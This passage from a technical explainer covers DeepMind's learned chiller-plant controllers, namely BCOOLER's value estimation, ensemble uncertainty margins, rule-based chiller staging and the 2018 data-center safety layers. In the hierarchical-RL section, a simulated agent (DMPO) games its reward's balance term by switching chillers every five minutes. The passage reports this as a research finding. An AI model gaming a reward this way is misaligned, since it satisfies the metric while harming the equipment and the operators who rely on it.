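Each prediction depends on what the controller does next. The training target for an action at 10:00 is the highest reading until 10:15, and the controller sends further actions at 10:05 and 10:10. The network therefore learns what happens when an action is followed by the kind of decisions in the records. Luo and colleagues call this behavior value estimation (BVE), which is the B in BCOOLER. When the controller's behavior changes, old records become a less reliable guide to what will follow an action. Daily retraining reduces this problem, as does the short horizon, which includes only two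 further decisions.

### Search instead of a policy network

Many reinforcement learning systems train a second network, called a policy network, that takes in the sensor readings and outputs an action directly instead of searching through candidate actions. This is much faster at decision time, so the one-minute limit would hardly matter.

Luo and colleagues decided against using a policy network because they thought it would be difficult to build one whose outputs satisfied all 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. They expected this to require careful tuning of the rewards for the different objectives. A policy network learns its limits through training, so each limit is one of many influences on its output. With search, the software can check each candidate action against the written limits and discard any that would violate them.

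Chervonyi and colleagues found some evidence of this difficulty in a simulated cooling plant. They tested three standard algorithms that use policy networks, and all three quickly learned to choose the number of chillers when there were no constraints. In a harder task, the chilled-water temperature had a limit, and choosing zero or three chillers ended the run. Only one algorithm found the best policy. Each algorithm had only three training runs per task, with the same settings throughout, and the experiment did not compare them with a search method. Still, BCOOLER had to handle far more constraints, and it had no simulator to practice in.

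The computation needed for search grows exponentially with the number of settings. Pruning kept it manageable for twelve settings, but for a larger plant the controller might have to use a coarser list of candidates or divide the decision into parts.

### Monte Carlo targets instead of temporal differences

The targets described above, which use the readings recorded after each action, are Monte Carlo targets. The main alternative is temporal-difference learning, or TD. A TD target uses only the first recorded reward and relies on the network's own estimate, *Q*, for everything after it:

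$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))$$

The advantage of TD is that π doesn't have to be the policy that produced the data. The learner can estimate what would have happened if a better controller had taken over at the next step. This is called off-policy learning, and it seems ideal for a plant whose records come mostly from an old rule-based program.

Luo and colleagues had several reasons for not using it. Off-policy learning is known to be unreliable when the learner has only a fixed set of records. The network has to estimate the value of actions that are rare or absent in the data, and its errors become part of the targets for further training.

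TD also works poorly with maximums and minimums. Total energy use is easy to split into the first step and the rest because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, but the average of a maximum doesn't generally equal the maximum of the averages. Suppose the water is at 44°F at the first step, and its later maximum is equally likely to be 42 or 46°F. A network that predicts averages will put the later maximum at 44°F, and combining this with the first reading gives an overall maximum of 44°F. But the overall maximum is 44°F half the time and 46°F the other half, so its average is 45°F. The TD target would be a full degree too low, which is dangerous when the temperature has an upper limit.

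Computing time was another reason to use Monte Carlo targets, which require only a lookup in the records. To calculate π(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) for a single training example, BCOOLER would have to search 100,000 candidates, so each pass through a month's 10,000 examples would take a billion candidate evaluations.

Using Monte Carlo instead of TD had little downside for BCOOLER. TD is most useful when an action's results take a long time to appear, and BCOOLER's 15-minute horizon covered only three readings.

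### Was the 2018 controller reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its actions which ones bring the most reward over time. News reports and research papers routinely apply the term to Google's data-center cooling. The trade magazine Electronics Cooling (2018), for example, said the new controller was based on reinforcement learning. But neither Gamble and Gao's announcement nor the 2016 post uses the term.

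In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) accepts BCOOLER as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning in the field but does not count Google's data centers. He would count them if a public primary source showed that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control. Predictive control uses a model of the plant to work out the best actions over a short period, carries out the first one, and then plans again. Somewhat inconsistently, he also writes in the same passage that BCOOLER builds on earlier reinforcement learning for Google's data centers.

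Luo and colleagues come close to meeting his condition. They write that BCOOLER was based on the data-center cooling work and that its core reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one used there. Their paper is a primary source because it comes from DeepMind and Google, the companies that built the 2018 controller, although neither Gamble nor Gao is an author. Luo and colleagues mention some differences, such as BCOOLER's larger number of constraints, but they don't describe the earlier algorithm, so readers can't tell how similar the two are.

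The published features can be compared directly:

| | 2017 patent | 2018 data-center controller | BCOOLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions considered | Every combination of discrete settings | Billions of potential actions | About 100,000 sampled candidates |
| Energy prediction | Future PUE, for example after an hour | Future energy use, horizon not published | Average power over 15 minutes |
| Predicted readings with limits | Temperature and pressure over an hour | Temperature, horizon not published | 24 readings over 15 minutes |
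| Exploration | Described as an option | Not mentioned | About 5 percent of decisions |
| Retraining | Described as an option | Improved with more data, schedule not published | Daily |

A control engineer could reasonably call BCOOLER predictive control with a learned model, because it looks only three steps ahead and trains its networks by ordinary regression on past records. It is also reinforcement learning, because it estimates the value of actions from experience, uses those estimates to choose better actions, deliberately tries some uncertain ones, and repeats the cycle each day with the new data. Luo and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

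There is evidence of a similar loop in the 2018 controller. Gamble and Gao published a graph in which the efficiency gain grows from 12 to about 30 percent over nine months, while the training data grows from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million examples. They attribute the improvement to the added data, which implies that the controller was retrained on records of its own operation. The patent is less clear evidence of this. Evans and colleagues write that the models use supervised learning, meaning training on examples with known answers, and also contain a reinforcement learning loop with a delayed reward.

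On balance, the 2018 controller should count as reinforcement learning if BCOOLER does. Rawat accepts BCOOLER, which its builders say was derived from the 2018 controller, so the evidence does not justify his stricter test for the older system. He is right that nobody has published the 2018 algorithm, and it is unknown whether that controller explored. Gamble and Gao say that it eliminated low-confidence actions, so the label "reinforcement learning" does not show that Google was running trial-and-error experiments on live servers.

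The case for calling the 2016 recommendation system reinforcement learning is weaker. Chervonyi and colleagues list its 40 percent saving as an example of reinforcement learning, and *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) includes the data-center work among the real-world tasks that inspired it, though a task can suit reinforcement learning without having been solved by it. Evans and Gao describe networks trained on historical data, whose predictions were used to recommend actions and check them against the limits. They mention neither exploration nor retraining on the results, so "supervised prediction" describes what they reported more accurately.

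## How uncertainty in the predictions is used to reject actions

A predicted water temperature of 44.7°F is acceptable under a 45°F limit if such predictions are usually within a tenth of a degree, but not if they are often a full degree off. DeepMind's controllers therefore estimated how uncertain their predictions were. Gamble and Gao write that the 2018 data-center controller calculated its confidence that each potential action was a good one, and eliminated the actions in which it had low confidence.

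DeepMind's 2018 description of its data-center controller lists rejecting low-confidence actions among eight safety mechanisms, but it gives no threshold for low confidence and doesn't say how confidence is calculated. It also doesn't define a "good" action, so the confidence could concern the energy savings, the temperature or both. The 2017 patent and the BCOOLER paper both describe measuring uncertainty with an ensemble of models, so the 2018 controller probably did this too.

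### How ten networks come to disagree

A single network's prediction doesn't show how far off it might be. Predictions from several networks trained on the same task tend to be close together where there is plenty of data and further apart where there is little. Suppose a plant's chillers have always run between 42 and 46°F. For a setpoint of 44°F, ten networks might predict maximum water temperatures within 0.2°F of each other. For 51°F, they have to extrapolate, and their predictions might scatter over 3°F. The ensemble spread, σ, measures this scatter.

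Ten networks trained in exactly the same way would be identical, so their training has to differ. In the patent by Evans and colleagues, the software draws records at random with replacement to make, for example, ten datasets, and trains one model on each. Some records appear several times in a dataset and others not at all. BCOOLER's ten networks all learned from the same data, but started from different random weights and received the examples in different orders.

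This second approach comes from another DeepMind paper, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which found that resampling made the results worse. A resampled dataset contains only about 63 percent of the distinct records, so a BCOOLER network trained on one would have learned from about 6,300 of a month's 10,000 examples. In medical imaging, *Lost in the Folds* (2026) compares five networks trained on different subsets of the data with five that differ only in their random seeds, and recommends varying only the seeds to detect unreliable predictions.

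BCOOLER used only part of the original method, however. In the 2016 version, each network *m* outputs a prediction μ<sub>*m*</sub> and also an estimate σ<sub>*m*</sub>² of the noise around it. With *M* networks, the total variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

where μ<sub>*</sub> is the average prediction. The first term is the noise that the networks expect, and the second is their disagreement. BCOOLER's networks minimized squared error and output only a prediction, so its σ contains only the second term. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this shortcut on 20 points from a noisy curve and found it inferior to learning the noise as well.

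### Three uses of the spread

BCOOLER calculates a spread for each of its 25 predictions and uses these spreads in three ways:

| Where the spread enters | Calculation | Effect of a larger spread |
|---|---|---|
| Test against an upper limit, at every step | μ<sub>*c*</sub> + ασ<sub>*c*</sub> ≤ *u* | The candidate is more likely to fail |
| Energy score in normal operation, about 95% of steps | μ<sub>*E*</sub> + ασ<sub>*E*</sub> | The candidate ranks lower |
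| Energy score when exploring, about 5% of steps | μ<sub>*E*</sub> − ασ<sub>*E*</sub> | The candidate is more likely to be picked |

Only the margin applied before the constraint check can reject an action. An action with very uncertain savings can still be chosen if the predicted savings are large enough, and one with a very uncertain temperature passes the check if the predicted temperature is far enough below the limit. Gamble and Gao describe a stricter rule, under which low confidence alone removes an action. The patent by Evans and colleagues describes the energy penalty and the exploration bonus, both applied to predicted PUE, but doesn't describe a margin before the constraint check.

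Luo and colleagues use the same constant, α = 1, in all three places. An operator who raised it to 2 for a wider safety margin would also double the bonus for uncertain actions during exploration. Separate constants would avoid this.

BCOOLER makes about 14 exploratory decisions a day. These can reduce energy savings, but they don't relax any limit, because BCOOLER picks them only from actions that have passed the constraint test.

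Exploratory actions may break limits less often than normal ones, because normal operation always picks the action with the best score, which is often right next to a limit. If the scores are in kilowatts, a 100 kW advantage makes an action only about 2.7 times as likely to be picked during exploration, so exploration ranges widely over the remaining candidates. But it also favors unfamiliar actions, and the temperature predictions for those may be poor too.

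### What a margin of one standard deviation buys

Suppose the prediction errors follow a normal distribution and σ correctly gives their size. An action exactly at the threshold has a predicted maximum α standard deviations below the limit, so it breaks the limit if the reading comes out more than α standard deviations above the prediction. The probability is

$$P(Z > \alpha) \approx \begin{cases} 16\% & \text{if } \alpha = 1 \\ 2.3\% & \text{if } \alpha = 2 \end{cases}$$

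where *Z* is a standard normal variable. Actions further inside the limit are safer. But warmer chilled water usually saves power, which gives BCOOLER a reason to choose actions near the threshold. If it did so all day, about 46 of its 288 decisions would lead to a violation.

A wider margin increases energy use. If σ is 0.5°F and the limit is 45°F, BCOOLER can accept a predicted maximum of 44.5°F with α = 1 but only 44.0°F with α = 2. With α = 2, the water therefore has to be half a degree colder whenever this limit determines BCOOLER's choice. The two commercial sites tolerated small violations of the observation constraints, so α = 1 was a defensible choice there. It would be much too low for a limit that protects servers from shutting down, unless there were another safeguard.

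### Why the chosen action is riskier than a typical one

The 16 percent figure applies to one action considered alone. But BCOOLER's search tends to pick actions for which the networks have underestimated the temperatures, a case of what the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls exploiting the model's blind spots.

An invented case shows the size of the effect. Suppose 100 candidates would each take the water to 45.5°F, which is 0.5°F over the limit. The errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, and σ is correctly 0.5°F. With α = 1, a candidate passes only if its predicted maximum is 44.5°F or less, so the prediction has to be at least 1°F too low. That is two standard deviations, which has a probability of about 2.3 percent. The probability that at least one candidate passes is

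$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{100} \approx 90\%$$

With α = 2 it falls to about 13 percent, but with 1,000 such candidates it rises to about 74 percent. BCOOLER typically had about 100,000 candidates in all.

Real errors would not be independent, because the same ten networks score every candidate, and two actions that differ by half a degree in one setpoint will have nearly the same error. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the probability that at least one bad candidate passes falls from 90 percent to about 38 percent. If all the errors are identical, the candidates pass or fail together, and the probability falls to 2.3 percent. An average of 2.3 of the 100 bad candidates pass in each case, but correlation concentrates them in fewer steps. Correlation can also make a mistake last longer, because BCOOLER uses the same networks until the next daily retraining and may repeat the error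 while conditions stay similar.

In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on other engineering problems, such as water networks and chemical reactors. They set a margin that covered the model's error at about 90 percent of randomly chosen points, but it covered the error for as few as 17 percent of the decisions an optimizer returned.

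They also prove that coverage at random points does not by itself limit the risk at chosen points. In their example, the model is accurate at one edge of the permitted region, and its predictions become increasingly optimistic toward the other. The optimizer always chooses a corner of the region, and the costs determine which one. Depending on the costs, anywhere from none to all of its decisions break the true limit, even though the margin covers random points exactly as intended, and raising the intended coverage doesn't help.

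*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) presents an earlier method that does offer a guarantee for optimized decisions. The guarantee assumes that, both among points that truly satisfy the limit and among those that don't, whether the optimizer accepts a point is independent of whether the margin covers the model's error there. This assumption is hard to accept for an optimizer that tends to select points where the model's prediction is too low.

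### Errors that leave the spread small

Some errors barely affect σ because all ten networks make them together. One source of these errors is random variation in weather and occupancy. Consider again the action after which the water peaks at either 44.4 or 45.2°F, depending on how many people come into the building. Well-trained networks will all predict the average, 44.8°F, so σ will be close to zero and the margin will give almost no protection. Networks that also learned the noise would predict a standard deviation of 0.4°F. Adding this to the average gives 45.2°F, so the action would fail the test for a 45°F limit. More data doesn't solve this problem for BCOOLER. As the networks learn, their predictions tend to converge and the margin shrinks, but weather and occupancy vary as much as before.

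Networks with the same design and data can also share a systematic mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on a simulated curve with a steep, complicated stretch. The networks smoothed over that stretch similarly, so their predictions differed little there, even though they were clearly wrong. A chiller plant could have such a stretch where an extra machine starts and conditions change abruptly.

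*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) found that, for controllers that learn from fixed records, the spread of an ensemble's predictions could be inadequate when the records contained only a narrow range of behavior. Its method added a second penalty to keep the controller close to recorded actions. BCOOLER's scoring formula had no such penalty, and its first records came from a rule-based controller that rarely varied some settings. If a setting never changes in the data, all ten networks may learn to ignore it, and their predictions will then agree even for values that are not in the data.

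A faulty sensor can also make the whole ensemble wrong. The networks learn to predict sensor readings, so if the sensor on the supply pipe reads 2°F too low, they can all predict 44°F when the water will be at 46°F.

### How closely the spread matches real errors

Recent measurements suggest that the raw spread is a useful warning but a poor ruler. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained five networks to predict air pressure and friction on car bodies. Typical errors, measured as a root mean square, were about three times the spread. Ranges that should have contained 95 percent of the true values contained 68 percent. If BCOOLER's σ were too small by the same factor, its margin would protect much less than the normal calculation suggests:

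| Margin (α) | Chance of a violation at the threshold if σ is accurate | If errors are three times σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 37% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% |

The factor of three comes from one set of car simulations. *UNIQ* (2026), which covers offline reinforcement learning (training on fixed records), likewise treats the spread as a reliable sign of unfamiliar situations, but notes that its scale depends on the task. A value of α that works for one plant, or for one sensor in it, may therefore be wrong for another.

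Ten networks also give only a rough estimate of their own standard deviation. Under ideal conditions, its relative error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(S-1)}}$$

for *S* networks, according to Tangsali and colleagues. That is 35 percent for five networks and 24 percent for ten, so a spread that should be 0.5°F will often come out as 0.4 or 0.6°F.

Comparing predictions with known results for 100 cars held back from training, and multiplying the spread accordingly, largely corrected its scale. Coverage rose to about 95 percent and stayed there even for two body styles absent from the training data. But on the less familiar of these styles, the pressure error was 35 percent higher than on the familiar cars, while the spread was only 11 percent higher. The spread still tended to be larger where the errors were larger, which supports using it to rank actions by risk.

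Researchers disagree about how much uncertainty an ensemble misses. Jiménez and colleagues compared ten networks, the same number as in BCOOLER, with a much larger set trained on 20 different samples of data. The ten networks captured the variation due to random training but missed the variation due to the choice of data. Resampling the data, as in the patent, still gave estimates that were too low, so Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating the spread as a lower bound. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also finds that such ensembles capture the variation due to random training, but this variation appears to be the larger part of the uncertainty that more data could remove. The share that ensembles capture may also depend on model size. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) finds that it grows as language models get larger. It is unclear whether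 this trend extends to BCOOLER's networks, which were tiny by comparison.

BCOOLER avoided two known weaknesses of ensembles. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that ensembles that save computation by sharing parts of one network among their members were very unreliable on hard tasks. BCOOLER trained ten complete networks. They also showed that if all the networks learn from one shared, deliberately cautious estimate of the future, the penalty for uncertainty can turn into a bonus. This happened for at least some actions in 221 of 1,000 small simulations. BCOOLER's networks learned from recorded readings, which don't depend on any network's estimate.

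On their hardest tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues subtracted four or eight standard deviations from the predicted reward, whereas BCOOLER subtracted one (α = 1). The difference is partly reasonable, because their controllers could not collect new data to correct their mistakes, while BCOOLER retrained every day. Even so, α = 1 is a mild penalty by the standards of this research.

The best way to choose α for a plant would be to compare the predictions with the outcomes for actions the controller actually sent. Thind and colleagues similarly calibrate their margins on returned decisions, and every margin they certified stayed within its target violation rate on new problems. A cooling plant produces the necessary data as it runs, since the true maximum is known 15 minutes after each action, which gives 288 comparisons per day of control. Thind and colleagues' formal guarantee would not carry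 over directly, because successive readings are related and the networks change daily, but a few weeks of comparisons would show whether one standard deviation was enough. Luo and colleagues published no such comparison.

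## Decisions with effects over hours, and separate operating modes

A safety margin, however wide, covers only errors within BCOOLER's 15-minute prediction horizon. That horizon is long enough for a setting such as water flow, because the pumps reach a new flow within about five minutes and the old value then no longer matters, but it is too short for a decision to turn off a chiller.

Frequent starts wear out chillers, so one action constraint stopped them from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Software can easily enforce this limit by checking when a chiller last switched. But a chiller that has just stopped can't restart for two hours. Luo and colleagues explain that before turning one off, the controller has to predict whether the other *N* − 1 chillers can provide enough cooling for that whole period.

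### An action that is safe for 15 minutes

Suppose a plant has two chillers that can each deliver 400 tons of cooling. At 10:00 the load is 360 tons, the chilled water is at 44°F and its limit is 45°F. One chiller can carry this load and uses less power than two, so the controller turns the other off. But the building is filling up, and the load grows by 80 tons an hour. Assume that the water warms by 1°F for every 10 ton-hours of missing cooling. (All these numbers are invented.)

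| Time | Load | Shortfall with one chiller | Water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 360 tons | None | 44.0°F |
| 10:15 | 380 tons | None | 44.0°F |
| 10:30 | 400 tons | None | 44.0°F |
| 10:45 | 420 tons | 20 tons | 44.3°F |
| 11:00 | 440 tons | 40 tons | 45.0°F |
| 11:15 | 460 tons | 60 tons | 46.3°F |

At 10:00 the action passes the constraint test because the highest temperature in the next 15 minutes is 44°F. At 10:45 the networks predict that the water will reach its limit, but the two-hour limit rules out any candidate that restarts the stopped chiller before noon. Every candidate that leaves it off fails the temperature test once BCOOLER adds its margin, so BCOOLER has no action left to send. This can happen even if the networks' predictions are perfectly accurate.

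Predicting two hours ahead would address this, but BCOOLER had little data for it. A month of records covers only 360 separate two-hour periods, and the outcome of each also depends on 23 later decisions, the weather and the number of people in the building. Luo and colleagues add that different horizons may require different sensor readings as inputs, so a single horizon may be poorly suited to some predictions.

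### Hand-written rules for the number of chillers

Luo and colleagues used rules instead of the learned controller to decide how many chillers to run. They based the rules on expert knowledge of how many were safe to run and an analysis of past data. Once the rules had set the number, the learned controller searched for the best values of the other settings, still with a 15-minute horizon. Luo and colleagues call this a hierarchy of a high-level and a low-level agent, although only the low-level agent used learning.

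They did not publish the rules. Boldocký, Faulkner and colleagues (2026), in *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control*, give a typical rule of this kind. It uses the part-load ratio (PLR), which is the cooling delivered divided by the full capacity of the chillers that are running:

$$s_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \min(M,\; s_k + 1) & \text{if } \text{PLR}_k > t_{\text{high}} \\ \max(1,\; s_k - 1) & \text{if } \text{PLR}_k < t_{\text{low}} \\ s_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

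Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is the number of chillers running at step *k* and *M* is the number installed. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the plant from switching back and forth.

In the example above, the ratio at 10:00 is 360/800, or 0.45. A lower threshold of 0.5 would turn off a chiller and lead to the same failure. A rule that is safe for two hours has to leave room for growth:

$$L + 2g \le (N-1)\,C$$

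where *L* is the current load, *g* is the fastest growth to expect per hour, *N* is the number of chillers running and *C* is the capacity of each. With *g* at 80 tons, the plant may turn off its second chiller only when the load is 240 tons or less, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.3. On a day when the load stays at 360 tons, the plant will then run two chillers when one would do.

The rules therefore took over the choice of how many chillers to run, which Chervonyi and colleagues call the most important aspect of controlling a cooling plant because chillers use the most power. Luo and colleagues found in their records that two chillers used more power than one at a load of around 200 tons, but less at around 800. The number of chillers still appears among BCOOLER's twelve settings, but the learned controller had to accept the number the rules set. It kept control of settings such as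 the water temperatures, the condenser-water flow and the pumps.

Nobody measured how much extra energy this used at the live sites. A simulation of an office building in Brisbane suggests that the amount can be small if the rules are good. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, trained a controller to choose the condenser-water setpoint and how many of the two chillers to run. It learned to start the second chiller when the load reached about 92 percent of the first one's capacity. Over a summer week, it used 2.9 percent less energy than a fixed setpoint, matching the best result from an exhaustive hourly search. A tuned rule saved 1.6 percent, so the controller saved only 1.3 percentage points more. That difference is about as large as the modeling error, and it reflects the choice of setpoint as well as the number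 of chillers.

A campus study found much more room for improvement. Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, trained a controller that used a 24-hour load forecast to set the water flow through four chillers, which also determined which ones ran. Over two months it used 66 MWh, compared with 92 MWh for the existing rules and 74 MWh for a learned controller that looked only one step ahead. Planning further ahead therefore saved about 10 percent. The evaluation appears to have used fitted models and historical data rather than live control. The controller also had only a soft penalty for frequent switching, which wouldn't guarantee a two-hour limit.

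The two results differ partly because the campus rules were much further from the best possible control. BCOOLER's rules came from people who had studied the site's data, so they were probably closer to the tuned rule in Brisbane. Using these rules for this decision was sensible because the learned controller had little data and a mistake would last a long time.

Luo and colleagues left another decision, the order in which the chillers start, out of the experiment entirely. Operators can change this order only every few weeks, and it must balance the chillers' running times over several weeks. The controller would have had to predict several weeks ahead, and a three-month trial would have given it only a few such decisions to learn from.

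### Mechanical and free cooling

Some plants can switch between mechanical cooling, which uses compressors, and free cooling, which doesn't. Each mode has its own settings and limits. At one BCOOLER site, mechanical cooling had a separate temperature setpoint for each of three chillers, while free cooling had a single chilled-water temperature and its own number of chillers.

Luo and colleagues used one controller for both modes, with a technique they call action masking. The controller always produced all twelve values, and the plant used only those that applied to the current mode. In free cooling, for example, the plant presumably would not use the three setpoints for chillers with running compressors.

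This is simple, but it can waste some of the search. If BCOOLER tried four values for each of the three ignored setpoints, it would generate 64 versions of every action, differing only in those setpoints. A full list of 100,000 candidates would then contain only about 1,600 distinct choices. Giving the ignored setpoints fixed values would avoid the duplication. Luo and colleagues may have done this, but they don't explain the masking in detail.

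BCOOLER also had to decide when to change modes, which again requires looking further ahead than 15 minutes. On a spring morning, the air may be cold enough for free cooling at 8:00 and too warm by 9:30. If the two-hour limit applies to the compressors, a plant that turned them off at 8:00 can't restart them until 10:00. It is unclear whether the hand-written rules chose the mode as well as the number of chillers. The choice of mode would have come up often, because both trials ran between the cooler and warmer seasons.

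### A simulator with graded tasks

DeepMind researchers also worked on learning these slower decisions, but only in simulation. Chervonyi and colleagues built a semi-analytical simulator that uses equations for the chillers, towers and pumps, and commercial physics software for the water and heat moving between them. They compared it with data from a large commercial plant in the United States. It reproduced the general pattern of chiller power, though an exact match required tuning the coefficients. It also reproduced the change from one chiller being more efficient at low loads to two at high loads.

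They then defined tasks of increasing difficulty:

| Level | What the controller chooses | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The number of chillers, or one chiller temperature | None, or a restriction on the number of chillers |
| Medium | The number of chillers, in one version with the condenser temperature | A range for the chilled-water temperature, in one version with a restriction on the number of chillers |
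| Hard | All eight settings of the simulated plant | A range for the chilled-water temperature |

Breaking a hard limit ends the run, much as a real plant would take control away from the software. Soft limits lie inside the hard ones, so a designer could, for example, penalize water above 45°F and end the run at 48°F.

Policy-network algorithms were tested on three easy tasks and one medium task, and only DMPO found the best policy on all four. No results were reported for the hard task, which is the closest to running a whole plant.

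Each run also lasted only ten steps, or 50 simulated minutes, which was too short to test whether a controller would keep to a two-hour limit or whether turning off a chiller would prove to be a mistake an hour later. Longer runs were slow because each five-minute step took about 10 seconds to simulate, so a simulated year would take about 12 days. Chervonyi and colleagues did not release the code, and they left the transfer of trained controllers to real plants for future work.

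### Learning when to switch chillers

*Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used this simulator to replace the hand-written level with a learned one. A high-level agent either switches chillers on or off, or hands control to a low-level agent for a period it chooses, from 5 minutes to 4 hours. During that period, the low-level agent adjusts the chillers' temperature setpoints. Its reward depends on power use and on keeping the temperature within limits. The high-level agent's reward depends on power use, on running the required number of chillers, and on sharing the work equally between them.

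The test plant had two chillers, one of which had to be on at all times, and each run lasted 12 simulated hours. The researchers compared the hierarchy with the three single-agent algorithms from the earlier tests, a hand-written controller, and a pair of agents that could switch chillers only once an hour. DMPO, the best algorithm in the earlier tests, turned chillers on and off every five minutes, which would damage real machines. The hierarchy used each chiller for a few hours at a time. Over 20 runs, it used 10 percent less energy than DMPO and 17 percent less than the hand-written controller.

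The hand-written controller is a weak baseline for judging the hierarchy. It kept its chilled-water setpoint at 41°F, while the learned controllers could choose anything from 38 to 46°F. It also changed the number of chillers only after the temperature had left its permitted range.

DMPO's rapid switching came from the way the reward measured balance:

$$h = \frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -p_i \log p_i$$

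where *n* is the number of chillers and *p<sub>i</sub>* is chiller *i*'s share of the total running time. This measure is 0 if only one chiller has run and 1 if all have run equally. With two chillers, a controller can raise it from 0 to 1 by running each for five minutes. The hierarchy ran one chiller for the first four hours and scored 0 for balance all that time. Balance could add up to 30 points to the reward at each step, but low power use could add at most 4, so rapid switching paid well.

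DMPO ended training with a slightly higher total reward than the hierarchy. The hierarchy behaved better by a plant operator's standards, but that behavior didn't earn more reward. The hierarchy's high-level agent could still choose a period of five minutes, so the design didn't guarantee two hours between switches, as an action constraint does. The most cautious design would combine a learned choice of when to switch with a fixed limit on how often.

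The researchers also tried training with only 28 days of simulated data, to imitate the shortage of data at a real site. The hierarchy still gave the best balance of few temperature violations, long rests between starts and low power use. But the experiments took about 14 million processor-core hours in total, and the researchers had not tested the method in a real plant.

### Chiller staging in later field systems

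There appears to be no published account of this learned hierarchy running a real plant. The nearest later work comes from Phaidra, which Jim Gao and two others founded in 2019, according to Singh and Levstik's *Semantic Blindness*. Phaidra's slides in IDEA's *Prepare your District Energy Systems for AI Integration* (2023) list the number of chillers among the settings its software can control, and chiller starts and stops among the limits.

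Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) describes a two-level system at a drug manufacturing campus in Pennsylvania. Four agents each ran one chiller plant, but the overall results were weaker than in an earlier trial at a single plant. Phaidra and Merck concluded that the connected plants needed to work together, and in early 2023 Phaidra added a fifth agent to divide the load among them. DeepMind's hierarchy differed in that it separated slow decisions from fast ones. Phaidra doesn't report the fifth agent's savings separately.

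Phaidra now also sells a "Chiller Staging Agent" for staging decisions, which BCOOLER's builders left to hand-written rules. *Maximize resilience and token production across your AI factory infrastructure* says the agent starts chillers ahead of spikes in a data center's power use, but doesn't explain how it works or report its results separately. Trane (2026) lists chiller rotation, staging and sequencing among the functions of its plant-control software, and offers AI optimization alongside it.

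## Checks at the plant and the return to rule-based control

After the learned controller chooses an action, other software can still block the command or take over control. In Google's data centers, the action goes through two checks before it reaches any equipment. Software in the cloud checks it against safety constraints that the data center's operators defined. The local control system at the data center then checks it against its own constraints. Gamble and Gao call this two-layer verification.

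The plant's check is useful even if both lists contain the same limits, because a bug in the sending software could change a value after the cloud check, or an intruder could send their own commands. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Gao recalls an early test in a 90-megawatt data center. A colleague submitted a code change from his laptop, and a chiller the size of a bus started up next to them. The test showed that software in the cloud could run heavy machinery, which is a good reason for the plant to check the commands it receives.

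### The eight mechanisms of 2018

Two-layer verification is one of eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao list. The table shows them roughly in the order they take effect.

| Mechanism | What it detects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Actions in which the controller has low confidence | Removes them before the controller chooses |
| Two-layer verification | Actions that break a limit on the cloud list or the local list | Checks each action twice before the plant carries it out |
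| Constant communication | Presumably a lost connection between the cloud and the plant | Keeps the two in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Violations of the safety constraints while the AI is in control | Watches the system so that failover can start |
| Automatic failover | A violation by the AI control system | Puts the system into a "neutral state" |
| Smooth transfer | Nothing by itself | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
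| Rules and heuristics as backup | Nothing by itself | Run the plant after AI control ends |
| Human override | Anything an operator notices | Overrules any AI action |

Most of these descriptions are a single line in the announcement. Gamble and Gao did not publish the limits on either list, the size of violation that starts a failover, or how quickly monitoring detects a violation. They also did not say what happens to an action that fails a check, how often the system failed over, or what the neutral state is.

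A patent application by Gao, Gamble and colleagues fills some of these gaps. The inventors include Dan Fuenffinger, an operator who worked with the 2018 system, so the application probably reflects Google's thinking, although it doesn't show what the data centers used. In this design, a controller at the plant checks whether to adopt the proposed settings. If they are unsafe, it may hold the plant at the last known good settings while it switches to the rule-based controller.

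The neutral state may be this temporary hold, a fixed set of cautious settings, or rule-based control. Holding the last settings is safe if the plant has just rejected a bad new command. But if the water is warming because of settings the plant accepted half an hour ago, holding them lets the problem grow, so the hold has to be short.

Returning smoothly to rule-based control involves a similar compromise. Suppose the learned controller has set the chilled water to 47°F and the rule-based setpoint is 42°F. An immediate change could drive the compressors to full power and start an extra chiller that is needed only briefly. Lowering the setpoint by 0.2°F per minute avoids this but takes 25 minutes, during which the water may stay too warm. A sensible design would change the setpoint slowly after a lost connection and faster after a temperature violation. Nobody has published how Google's system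 handled this.

### Lost connections and erratic commands

The plant can keep cooling for a while without the cloud because the local controllers hold their last setpoints. But those setpoints become less suitable as the load and weather change, so the plant needs a way to detect when the connection has failed.

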